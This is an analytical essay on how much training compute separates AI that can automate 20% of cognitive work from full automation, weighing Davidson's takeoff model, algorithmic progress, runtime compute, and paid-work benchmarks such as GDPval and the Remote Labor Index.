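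*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts growth in effective compute at about tenfold, or 1 OOM, a year. This figure combines three annual growth rates: about 1.5-fold for computation per dollar, 2.5-fold for hardware spending and threefold for the efficiency of methods. Their product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. The report also says the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, or 0.6 OOMs, which is close to the 3.75-fold product of the first two rates.

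The table adds that 0.6 to each estimate of progress in methods. The last column shows how much the physical training run grows while effective compute grows by 4 OOMs.

| Estimate of progress in methods | Gain per year | OOMs a year from methods | OOMs a year in total | Growth of the physical run over 4 OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's assumption | 1.3 times | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2,200 times |
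| Ho and colleagues, language models to 2023 | 2.7 times | 0.4 | 1.0 | 220 times |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scale | 6 times | 0.8 | 1.4 | 56 times |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 1.2 | 1.8 | 22 times |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 10 times |

If methods improve sixfold a year, they cover more than half of a 4 OOM gap, and the physical training run has to grow only 56-fold. The combined growth rate of 1.4 OOMs a year matches the rate implied by Epoch AI's capability index, but this isn't independent confirmation because both figures rely on the same Llama models to convert capability into compute. With Ho and colleagues' full range for methods, the combined rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.3 OOMs a year.

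### Does one multiplier fit every scale?

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. The external reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought this was wrong, and that software should enter the formula as an exponent on hardware instead of a multiplier.

The reviewer again cited the comparison of LSTMs with transformers in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), which trained both designs to predict the next moments of recorded speech. Both approached the same lowest possible loss, 0.306, but the transformer approached it faster as compute increased. The loss above that limit was proportional to C^−0.167 for LSTMs and C^−0.197 for transformers, where C is training compute. Halving this excess loss took 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a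 transformer.

LSTMs did better in small runs, and the reviewer put the crossover at 3.5e18 FLOP. Setting the two losses equal gives:

LSTM compute ÷ 3.5e18 = (transformer compute ÷ 3.5e18)^1.18

At 3.5e18 FLOP, the transformer saves no compute compared with an LSTM. At 1e24 FLOP, an LSTM needs about 10 times as much compute to match it, and at 1e36 about 1,400 times as much. A forecaster who assumed the tenfold advantage at 1e24 still held at 1e36 would underestimate the transformer's advantage by a factor of about 150. If three more improvements of this kind arrived before AGI, the forecast would be off by a factor of several million.

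Such improvements also shrink the gap, and three of them would reduce it from 4 OOMs to 2.4. But the calculation extrapolates a curve from fairly small speech models to training runs more than 17 OOMs larger than the crossover point, and the two slopes may not stay the same over that distance.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first added and removed individual improvements in small transformers, such as different ways of marking the position of words. Most of these saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the change from LSTM to transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain stayed under 100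 times, far short of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, a larger difference than in speech. A transformer with 2017 design features had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the exponent. With these exponents, a 4 OOM gap for LSTMs becomes a 2.9 OOM gap for transformers.

Extending the curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the later switch to Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefits of both grow with scale. Most of the apparent progress in methods would then depend on developers having more compute.

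The total is very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. The largest transformers in the experiment had 29 million parameters and took about 2e17 FLOP to train by the 6 × N × D rule, so the 2023 figure lies nearly 5 OOMs beyond the data. Changing the difference by 25% in either direction moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the results at 1e16 FLOP. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues also tried models with changing exponents, which fitted the historical results about as well as a single multiplier did, so the historical record alone can't show which is right.

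If gains do grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train ever larger transformers of one modern type and never improve the design. Their methods appear to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but show no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient.

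Effective compute is measured relative to 2020, when developers had already adopted transformers. The software multiplier therefore excludes the gain from that switch, the biggest in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Rates of software progress from 2012 to 2023 are thus a doubtful guide to the years after 2020, though the study also leaves out reasoning models and other advances since 2023.

Chinchilla scaling came after 2020. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its benefit at 3.7-fold for a run of 1.3e22 FLOP, and in their formula the benefit grows roughly with the square root of compute in very large runs. By that formula, 4 OOMs under the old scaling rule would shrink to 2 under the new one. That reduction is probably too large, because developers with that much compute would have noticed that the old rule was failing. Davidson's definition also gives the experts of 2020 several years to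 experiment, which would have been long enough to find the mistake. He deducts 1 OOM, which is between no reduction and the full reduction of 2.

Finding better methods may itself take a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and test, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from small versions. If hardware stopped growing, progress in methods would probably slow, so methods and hardware can't completely replace each other.

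### Spending more at runtime

Developers can also leave the training run as it is and use more compute each time the model works. They can let it reason at length before it answers, or let it try many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. Repeated attempts are very useful for writing a computer program that has to pass a set of tests. They are much less useful for legal advice, where nobody can easily tell which of 50 answers is right, and they don't help at all if the model makes the same mistake every time.

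In *GATE*, training compute and runtime compute together determine which tasks AI can do, so more of one can make up for less of the other. A simple version of the trade looks like this:

training compute required = T ÷ x^s

runtime cost per task = c × x

Without the trade, T is the training compute and c is the cost per task. The trade increases runtime compute per task by a factor of x, and each extra OOM of runtime compute saves s OOMs of training compute. If s is 1, using 100 times as much compute on each task makes up for a training run 100 times smaller.

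The smaller model is cheaper to run. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute has a tenth of the parameters, so each token costs about a tenth as much. It could therefore generate 1,000 times as many tokens per task as the larger model for about 100 times the cost.

Nobody knows how far developers can substitute runtime compute for training compute. The reviewer quotes Davidson as saying that the evidence supports a trade of "at least a few OOMs" (orders of magnitude), but no more without additional tricks, while a theoretical argument suggests that the trade could continue almost indefinitely. The reviewer's own analysis of one model put the limit at about 3 OOMs. Davidson left this trade turned off in his simulation. The reviewer thought he should turn it on, because developers would surely use it and the results were very sensitive to it.

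Reasoning models provide some evidence from practice. An Epoch AI estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite equates the change from ordinary models to reasoning models with a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models have substantially higher running costs. That is 1 OOM, a quarter of Davidson's best guess for the gap. Ord estimates that 2 OOMs of runtime compute replace 4 OOMs of reinforcement learning compute. This saves far less than 4 OOMs of the whole training run, because reinforcement learning started as a small part of it.

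Whether replacing training compute with runtime compute narrows the gap between partial and full automation depends on which tasks it helps with. Suppose automating 20% of cognitive work requires a training run of 1e32 FLOP and AGI requires 1e36, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and that extra runtime compute can replace 3 OOMs of training. If this works only for the hardest tasks, the requirement for AGI falls to 1e33 FLOP and the gap shrinks to 1 OOM. If it works equally well for easier tasks, the requirement for 20% automation also falls, to 1e29 FLOP, and the gap remains 4 OOMs.

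Expensive reasoning at runtime makes most sense for difficult and valuable work, because customers will pay far more for a new drug than for a routine email. But the work that is hardest for AI often has no quick way to check the result, and repeated attempts are least useful for such work.

Running costs would be much higher in any case. At Davidson's 2023 price, a machine with the raw speed of a human brain costs $10 an hour. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computation to do an hour of human work, that hour would cost $10,000, and the world's chips could run only a thousandth as many copies. Davidson accepts in the *Takeoff speeds report* that it would then make more sense to track when automation becomes profitable than when AI can first do the work.

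Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would bring the $10,000 hour back down to $10 in five years. The prices developers charge for a given benchmark score have fallen faster, by between 5-fold and 13-fold a year since 2023, which would shorten the wait to roughly three to four years. More runtime compute therefore replaces some of the extra training compute, but the resulting abilities are demonstrated before they are affordable to use.

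### What if no amount of compute is enough?

Effective compute only makes sense for tasks that the methods of 2020 could do at some scale. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence through scale alone. If he is right about even one essential kind of work, no amount of compute would let 2020 methods do it, so it has no finite height on Moravec's landscape and the effective FLOP gap is infinite.

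Suppose an old method can never bring its loss below 2.0, but a new one reaches 1.9 with 1e24 FLOP. No compute multiplier can express this improvement, because the old method can't reach 1.9 with any amount of compute. However, Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs and transformers were approaching the same limit, and Gundlach and colleagues also found nearly the same limit for both. An LSTM would therefore need an enormous but finite amount of compute to match a large transformer. This is only mildly reassuring, since both experiments measured the prediction of speech or text, which may not cover everything involved in running a company.

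The reviewer raised a similar problem but was much more optimistic than LeCun. Models that reason in steps seemed to the reviewer qualitatively different from models that only predict text, and no measure of training efficiency would capture the change. The reviewer thought another such trick might take AI the rest of the way within a few years. A missing method could mean that no amount of compute would close the gap with the old methods, but that the gap would close very quickly once someone found the new one.

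Researchers disagree about how often such discoveries matter. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains in their reconstruction, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer alone, and expect future progress to depend on new designs too. Genewein and colleagues say the gains came largely from many small improvements. Epoch AI suggests most of the gains may be due to better data. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a forecast of steady sixfold gains each year is misleading, because several slow years could precede a hundredfold jump.

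Defenders of effective compute can count a new method as a large multiplier. If the methods of 2020 need 1e36 FLOP for AGI and a new design needs 1e28, the design multiplies effective compute by 100 million. Even a new paradigm might have a finite multiplier, because researchers with enough compute could have found it by search. If the 1e41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor is enough for such a search, a design that needs 1e28 multiplies effective compute by at most 1e13, though simulating the environments in which animals evolved could raise that limit a great deal.

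This reply makes the claim untestable if forecasters choose the multiplier after they see the result, because any breakthrough would then confirm that enough compute would have been sufficient. To test the claim, researchers have to train an unchanged old method at several scales and compare it with the new one, as Gundlach and colleagues did with LSTMs. If the old method levels off below what the new one can do, the multiplier is infinite and LeCun's objection holds for that task. If it keeps improving, a finite multiplier remains plausible. Researchers can run this test for the abilities of small models, but not for AGI at 1e36 FLOP, where the claim rests on extrapolation.

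## How much cognitive work can AI do in 2026, and why is partial automation hard?

AI may already be close to the lower end of the gap, though nobody can test what it could do with 1e36 FLOP. If the best systems of 2026 can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, forecasters know roughly where the gap begins and only have to estimate how far away AGI is. Whether AI can do that much depends heavily on how one measures work. Judging by sales, AI does less than 1% of the world's cognitive work, but in one test, experts rated its work at least as good as a professional's about half the time.

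### Sales

If 20% of cognitive work is worth about $10 trillion a year, each 1% is worth about $500 billion. In 2023, Davidson found estimates of the AI market between $10 billion and $100 billion, and concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. Sales have grown greatly since then, but according to unaudited reports, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales are still well under $500 billion a year, so the same comparison still puts the share below 1%.

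The comparison probably understates what AI can do, because competition pushes the price of AI towards the cost of running it, which can be far below a wage. Suppose AI does an hour of work that would have cost $50 and the developer charges $2. Sales are then 4% of the value of the work, so $100 billion of sales would represent $2.5 trillion of work, or 5% of the total. At that price, AI could reach the 20% mark with sales of $400 billion. Sales also exclude work that AI could readily do but that nobody has given it yet.

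Sales can also overstate how much work AI does, because people pay for chatbots as entertainment and companies pay for trials that come to nothing. So neither low nor high sales would show whether AI is past the 20% mark.

### Two tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI on work from 44 mainly digital occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. The OpenAI team recruited professionals, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which was which.

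The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025.

Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, so a score of 47.6% could mean that the model always succeeds on about half the tasks, or that it succeeds about half the time on every task. In the first case an employer could hand over half the work, but in the second the employer would have to check everything. The grades are also partly subjective, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

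The other test gives much lower scores. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product designs, building plans, animations, video games and data analysis, and took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and it is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best system, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects.

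Scores have risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports an earlier Fable 5 result of 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects. Part of the improvement came from better software around the models, which counts as progress in Davidson's framework but doesn't require a larger training run.

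The two tests give such different results because the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are about four times as long on average, and one serious flaw fails a whole project. The tests also involve different skills. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, while much of the Remote Labor Index consists of video, sound, 3D models and technical drawings. GPT-5 did especially well at following instructions and calculating correctly in GDPval, but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects.

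The failures were often crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One system delivered an 8-second video when the client asked for 8 minutes, and others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to AI's inability to check its own work, especially when checking requires looking at a building or playing a game. AI did best at sound editing, simple images, written reports and interactive charts.

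| Test | Typical length for a person | What counts as success | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | 7 hours (mean) | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% in the original study, 70.9% for GPT-5.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours (mean), 11.5 (median) | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% |

A third test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has results for newer models. It consists of 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, with verifiable results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passes 43.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. Task length alone therefore doesn't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

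### From a test score to a share of work

Davidson weights tasks by pay, and doing the same for the Remote Labor Index lowers its figures. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. If Fable 5's successes were cheaper than average to the same degree, it would have completed about 7.5% of the projects by value.

On the other hand, a pass-or-fail test of whole projects gives no credit for partial success. Davidson counts the smallest subtasks separately, so an AI that did nine tenths of a project and failed the rest would get credit for the nine tenths. By his measure, the share of this work that AI can do is probably higher than the share of projects it passes.

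Test scores can also miss gains that an employer could get with a little engineering. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them by prompting the model to inspect its files, and its success rate against professionals rose by 5 percentage points. Since "readily perform" allows a year of such adjustments, a new model's score may be too low.

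A larger problem is that the tests leave out parts of real jobs. GDPval has no tasks that depend on conversation, proprietary software or much unwritten knowledge, and it provides all the relevant context upfront. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require working with a team or talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise as AI becomes more useful. But they argue that because the tasks are so self-contained, even high scores would not mean that AI can automate digital professions end to end.

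As a rough calculation, suppose half of all cognitive work, measured by pay, is digital, half of that is self-contained, and AI can do 70% of the self-contained part. AI can then do 17.5% of all cognitive work. The result rises to 29% if the three shares are 60%, 60% and 80%, and falls to 6% if they are 40%, 30% and 50%. Nobody has measured the first two shares well enough to choose between these results. The best systems of 2026 may be past 20% for self-contained digital work, but they are probably still below 20% for all cognitive work, which includes the thinking that nurses and plumbers do.

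### Who is using it?

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by the occupational task they involve. In early 2025, it found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations, but for three quarters in only about 4%. By January 2026, the 36% had risen to 49%.

These figures show how widely people have tried AI, not how much work it does. A task counts once enough conversations concern it, even if most people who do that task never use AI. Asking Claude about a contract is also very different from having it handle the contract. Surveys of whether firms use AI have a similar weakness, because a bank with one chatbot and a bank that has automated half its office work both answer yes.

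The use of AI can also lag years behind its abilities. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy because organisations had to change their rules and habits first, so they test AI's abilities directly.

When people do adopt AI, their work may change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that clients are combining skills in new ways. Projects that involve AI have larger budgets and more hours. AI may not be the cause, since clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to want it. But the finding is still a reason not to treat freelancers' total hours as a measure of what AI can't do, since AI could take over many of their old tasks while they spend the time on new ones. Davidson's fixed list of 2020 tasks wouldn't include those new tasks.

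### Why doing tasks isn't the same as automating work

In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock scored the tasks in US occupations by how suitable they were for machine learning. Most occupations had some suitable tasks, but few occupations could be automated completely. To benefit, employers would usually have to redesign jobs, separating the tasks for machines from the tasks for people.

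Even without a redesign, someone has to check the AI's work. Suppose a person can do a task in H hours, checking an AI's attempt takes R hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. If the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch:

expected time = R + (1 − p) × H

AI saves time only if its chance of success, p, is greater than R ÷ H, where R is the time a person needs to review an attempt and H is the time they need to do the task themselves. In GDPval, a task takes about 7 hours, and graders needed a little over an hour for each comparison. If R is 1 hour and p is 0.48, the expected time is 4.6 hours, which saves only about a third of the time. Letting the AI try a second time before the person takes over reduces the expected time to 3.4 hours if the attempts are independent, but an AI that misinterprets a request the first time will often misinterpret it again.

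For short tasks, checking the AI's work can take up all the time it saves. In a METR trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, with or without AI tools. The tools made them 19% slower, although they believed they had worked about 20% faster. They spent time reading the code the AI suggested and rejected more than half of it. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much AI changes programmers' speed now. It still shows that a system can do many parts of a job and save no time overall.

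Having another AI check the work would help if its checks were reliable. But on the Remote Labor Index, AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, according to The Decoder. A company that relied on them would have accepted a lot of bad work.

Errors also compound. If a project has ten parts, each of which must be right, and AI gets each part right independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the project is that probability to the power 10:

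| Success on each part | Success on the whole project |
| --- | --- |
| 69% | 2.5% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 93% | 48% |
| 99.5% | 95% |

The table's first two rows match the best Remote Labor Index scores in 2025 and 2026. Real projects don't divide so neatly into parts, and a good worker notices and fixes mistakes. But the table suggests how an AI can do most parts of a job well and still fail most projects, and how a moderate improvement on each part can multiply the number of projects it completes.

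Finally, the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. If writing code is 30% of the work of releasing a program and AI doubles the speed of that part, the whole job takes 85% as long as before, so programmers can release only 18% more software in the same time. Even if writing the code took no time at all, they could release only 43% more unless design, testing and approval also sped up.

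### Does that make the gap smaller?

Davidson thinks that if AI can take over part of a job only when it can do nearly all of it, useful partial automation will begin shortly before full automation. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives this argument a weight of 4 out of 5, more than it gives the comparisons between brains, but doesn't estimate the gap it implies in orders of magnitude of compute.

A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* models the argument with 100 basic tasks. Each job needs 90 of them, so any two jobs share most of their tasks. AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order. Practical difficulties keep it from taking over any part of a job until it has mastered 80 of the job's 90 tasks.

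The footnote doesn't translate this into compute, but one can do so by adding an assumption. Suppose that the last 80 tasks are spread evenly over 4 OOMs, or 0.05 OOMs each, and that the jobs use random sets of tasks. If AI could take over tasks one at a time, it would reach 20% of the work at the 20th task, and the gap would be 4 OOMs. With the barrier at 80 tasks, it reaches 20% only at the 88th:

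| Tasks AI must master before it can do part of a job | Tasks mastered when it can do 20% of all work | Gap (OOMs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 90 | 20 of 100 | 4.0 |
| 45 of 90 | 49 of 100 | 2.6 |
| 80 of 90 | 88 of 100 | 0.6 |

The result depends almost entirely on the height of the barrier, and Davidson's 80 out of 90 is only an illustration. That figure looks too high for much office work. In Merali's second experiment, a chat window alone made consultants and analysts much more productive, so AI didn't have to do nearly all of a consultant's job to be useful. The gain on multi-step tasks was far smaller, as one would expect if the barrier is real but differs between kinds of work.

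The barrier may also fall as AI improves. An early system might need someone to rewrite a plan in a special format before it could turn the plan into a presentation. A system that can open the same files and use the same software as an employee needs much less preparation. Employers could then start using AI for part of a job well before it can do the rest, and the gap would shrink less than Davidson's model implies.

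The external reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected to treating these difficulties as a smaller gap, because some of them are delays in deployment. Such delays can make the step from partial to full automation look shorter than it is. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of work in 2027 and all of it in 2031, and employers take three years to reorganise for the first kind of AI but hardly any time for the second. An observer would see 20% automation in 2030 and full automation a year later, and might infer a tiny gap. But AI could have been doing useful work since 2027 for anyone who reorganised faster, including the companies that develop it.

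The difference is extreme in the reviewer's example. In some models of AI research, AI improves its own software faster and faster until growth becomes almost instantaneous. That can happen only if the delay between inventing a method and using it also shrinks towards zero. With a fixed delay of even a few months, the growth rate would have to level off, and a model that replaced the delay with a smaller gap would not capture this. The reviewer wanted Davidson to model the delay explicitly or explain why it should vanish as AI approaches AGI.

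Davidson's definition partly answers the reviewer's objection. AI can't "readily" perform a task that would first require more than a year of reorganisation, so the definition itself moves the 20% mark closer to AGI. The objection is stronger against the simulation, which uses the gap to predict how AI speeds up research. That prediction should depend on whether a weaker system is unable to help or people simply haven't started using it.

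### The last few percent

The gap could also be much wider than the progress of 2025 and 2026 suggests, because full automation includes even the hardest task. Tests of paid work provide little evidence about the hardest tasks because they exclude work that depends on long relationships, unwritten knowledge or cooperation with other people, which may be among the last things AI learns to do. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index excludes.

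The need for reliability could also make the last tasks harder to automate. In the table of ten-part projects, going from 48% to 95% success requires cutting the error rate on each part from 7% to 0.5%. The S-curve fitted to benchmarks also flattens near the top, so the last few percent take a disproportionate amount of compute.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) models an economy in which some essential tasks need far more computation than others. In its example, an hour of physical work takes 7 orders of magnitude more runtime compute than an hour of cognitive work. If computing capacity grows by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. Workers still receive half of all income during the 80 years in between.

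The numbers are illustrative, and they are for the compute needed to run AI, not to train it. The effective FLOP gap doesn't include physical work, but much of the computation Bara has in mind goes into seeing and controlling movement. Davidson counts a plumber's second-by-second decisions about what to do with a wrench as cognitive. If those decisions are as hard for AI as Bara assumes, some of the difficulty of physical work belongs inside the gap.

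The last tasks may be easy to automate if they only need more of the abilities that AI already has. Davidson suggests that most jobs require similar abilities, so AI may master them at about the same time. Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI able to do all current remote work would have general skills much like a person's and could learn new jobs as they appeared. Such a system might learn the few remaining tasks with little extra training, as a capable new employee does. But a task could be last because it needs something else, such as data that nobody has recorded.

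There could be both a high barrier to partial automation and a very hard last task. In the version of Davidson's model with the barrier at 80 tasks, the gap is 0.6 OOMs. If the last of the 100 tasks takes 3 OOMs more than the model assumes, the gap becomes 3.6 OOMs. Nine jobs in ten need that task, so for most of the gap AI would do almost all the work in those jobs but couldn't fully take over any of them.

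## How are the estimates combined, and what do they imply about time?

The arguments about the gap disagree by several OOMs, and some of them give only a minimum or a direction. Davidson arrived at his best guess of 4 OOMs, with a range of 1 to 8, from five lines of evidence:

| Evidence | Gap it suggests (OOMs) |
| --- | --- |
| AGI training requirement and the limits of existing AI | under 9 |
| Growth of AI abilities with training compute | 5 |
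| Brain size, across species and among people | 2 |
| Practical difficulty of partial automation | smaller |
| Horizon length | more than 5 |
| Overall | 4 (1 to 8) |

He gives no formula for the last row. If "more than 5" counts as 5, the plain average of 5, 2 and 5 is 4, but he doesn't say he calculated it this way. He mostly explains the result by saying which gaps he finds implausible. A gap below about 2 OOMs seemed inconsistent with how AI had improved with training compute and with the likelihood that AI is much better at some tasks than others, while a gap far above 5 didn't seem to fit the brain evidence.

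Without the brain comparisons, the practical difficulty of partial automation would be the only reason to put the estimate below 5. The best guess therefore depends heavily on those comparisons, even though Davidson gave them modest weight.

### Why the simulated median is 3.3

Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with the Full Takeoff Model, drawing each input at random. Half of the draws for an input fall between a cautious value and his best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value. The median gap should therefore match his best guess of 4 OOMs, but it was 3.3.

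The difference arises because the program rejects some combinations of inputs. It rejects those implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of AI research and development, which Davidson considered false. It then redraws every input, including the gap, except the AGI training requirement. Cotra had already lowered the probability of small requirements because nobody seemed close to transformative AI, so redrawing the requirement would count the same fact twice.

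The model's curve shows how strict the filter is. Seven of its equal steps make up the gap, and the 1% mark lies about 10.3 steps below the AGI requirement. If that mark has to be above the largest training run, then, in OOMs:

gap < (7 ÷ 10.3) × (AGI training requirement − largest run)

With a requirement of 1e30 FLOP and the 2022 frontier of 3e24, the gap must be under 3.8 OOMs. The limit rises to 5.8 OOMs for a requirement of 1e33 and 7.8 for 1e36. The filter removes only simulations that combine a low requirement with a wide gap, so the median gap falls.

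These limits are tighter than those in the section on training requirements, which assumed only that AI was below 20%, but they depend on the part of the curve below 20%, where there is very little evidence. If going from 1% to 20% took as much compute as going from 20% to 100%, the limit for a requirement of 1e30 would drop from 3.8 to 2.8 OOMs. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the figure of 3.3 as a more precise version of the 4.

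### Should anyone average lower bounds?

Suppose three divers explore different parts of a lake and report that it is at least 10, 20 and 40 metres deep. The lake is then at least 40 metres deep. Averaging the reports would give 23 metres, which is too low because one diver has already been deeper than that.

The external reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought Davidson was wrong to average the brain comparisons with the spread between language benchmarks, since each gives only a minimum for the gap. The reviewer argued that when several minimums differ, one should roughly take the largest rather than let the smaller ones lower the estimate.

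The reviewer's method gives a gap of more than 4 OOMs, or perhaps more than 8 if the extra compute for reinforcement learning has to be added. Combining the lower limit of 4 with Davidson's upper limit of 9 leaves a range of about 4 to 9 OOMs, which eliminates the lower half of Davidson's range.

The logic is sound, but the minimum of 4 OOMs is uncertain. Each minimum is an estimate with a large error, and the largest of several such estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. Based on the benchmark evidence, about 3 OOMs is a safer minimum.

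The practical difficulty of partial automation can make the gap smaller than the spread in difficulty between individual tasks, so it also doesn't provide a lower bound. Someone who believes in a gap of 1 or 2 orders of magnitude has to rely on this argument about practical difficulty, because the brain comparisons can't rule out a larger gap.

### Other estimates, with other starting points

*GATE* expresses the gap as a fraction of the distance that AI still had to go at the start of 2025:

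gap fraction = (compute for 100% − compute for 20%) ÷ (compute for 100% − largest run so far)

The paper sets the AGI requirement at 1e36.5 FLOP and the largest run at 5e25 FLOP, a difference of 10.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). It gives the gap between partial and full automation as a fraction of that difference, 0.52 in one place and 0.55 in another, so the gap is 5.6 or 5.9 OOMs. The allowed range for the fraction, 0.4 to 0.8, corresponds to a gap of 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs.

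Epoch AI derived the fraction from a guess about how much compute partial automation would take. Several studies suggested that AI might automate a substantial amount of work within a decade, and a decade of growth at the rate Epoch AI assumed would bring training runs to about 1e30.5 FLOP. The gap is the 6 OOMs between that and 1e36.5 FLOP. For the low end of the range, Epoch AI supposed that 2 OOMs might take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy, and doubled that to 4 OOMs to cover the other half.

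Two details make the result hard to compare with Davidson's. The formula starts at 20%, but the accompanying table starts at the easiest task AI can't yet do, and the model assumes machines have already automated 10% of all labour tasks. *GATE* also sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 in 2025 but takes its requirement from Cotra, who counted in 2020 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, the requirement in 2025 FLOP would be about 2.4 OOMs lower. With the near end still at 1e30.5, the gap would shrink to about 3.6 OOMs.

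People who expect AGI soon often assume both a low compute requirement and a small gap. One such setting for the Full Takeoff Model uses a requirement of 3e29 FLOP and a gap of 2 orders of magnitude. If the returns to software research are also twice what Davidson assumed, AI in the simulation automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with runaway growth in 2028.

A 2025 revision of the model lowers the compute required for full automation but keeps Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs between 20% and 100% automation. It adds another 2 OOMs between 1% and 20%. If the AI systems of late 2024 had about 1e27 effective FLOP and could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, full automation would need about 2e32 effective FLOP. The gap between 1% and 100% is 8 OOMs in the revision's cautious version and 4.5 in its aggressive version.

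The economists Korinek and Suh (2024) present a more general version of the idea in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by the computation a machine needs to perform them, which is closer to runtime compute than to training compute. They ask whether the difficulty of human tasks has a finite upper limit, but don't estimate the compute gap between partial and full automation.

In their bounded case it does, because the brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. A steadily rising level of automation must then reach 100% at some point. In their unbounded case, some tasks always remain. One of their examples is a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks left for people falls as a power of compute:

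share left for people = (compute ÷ starting compute)^−k

Suppose k is 0.25. Going from 20% automation to 60% halves the share left for people and takes 1.2 OOMs. Going from 20% to 99% takes 7.6 OOMs, and going from 20% to 99.9% takes 11.6. The gap to 100% is infinite, although most of the work is automated within the first 2 or 3 OOMs. A single figure for the gap is nearly useless for such a distribution, and forecasters would have to say which share of automation they mean.

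Korinek and Suh also partly answer the worry that new tasks will keep appearing. They divide work into units much smaller than a job, such as reading a result or deciding whether to try again. A new occupation combines these old units in a new way. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for instance, uses abilities that people had long before chatbots existed. If that is right, the list of tasks can stay fixed even though the list of jobs changes.

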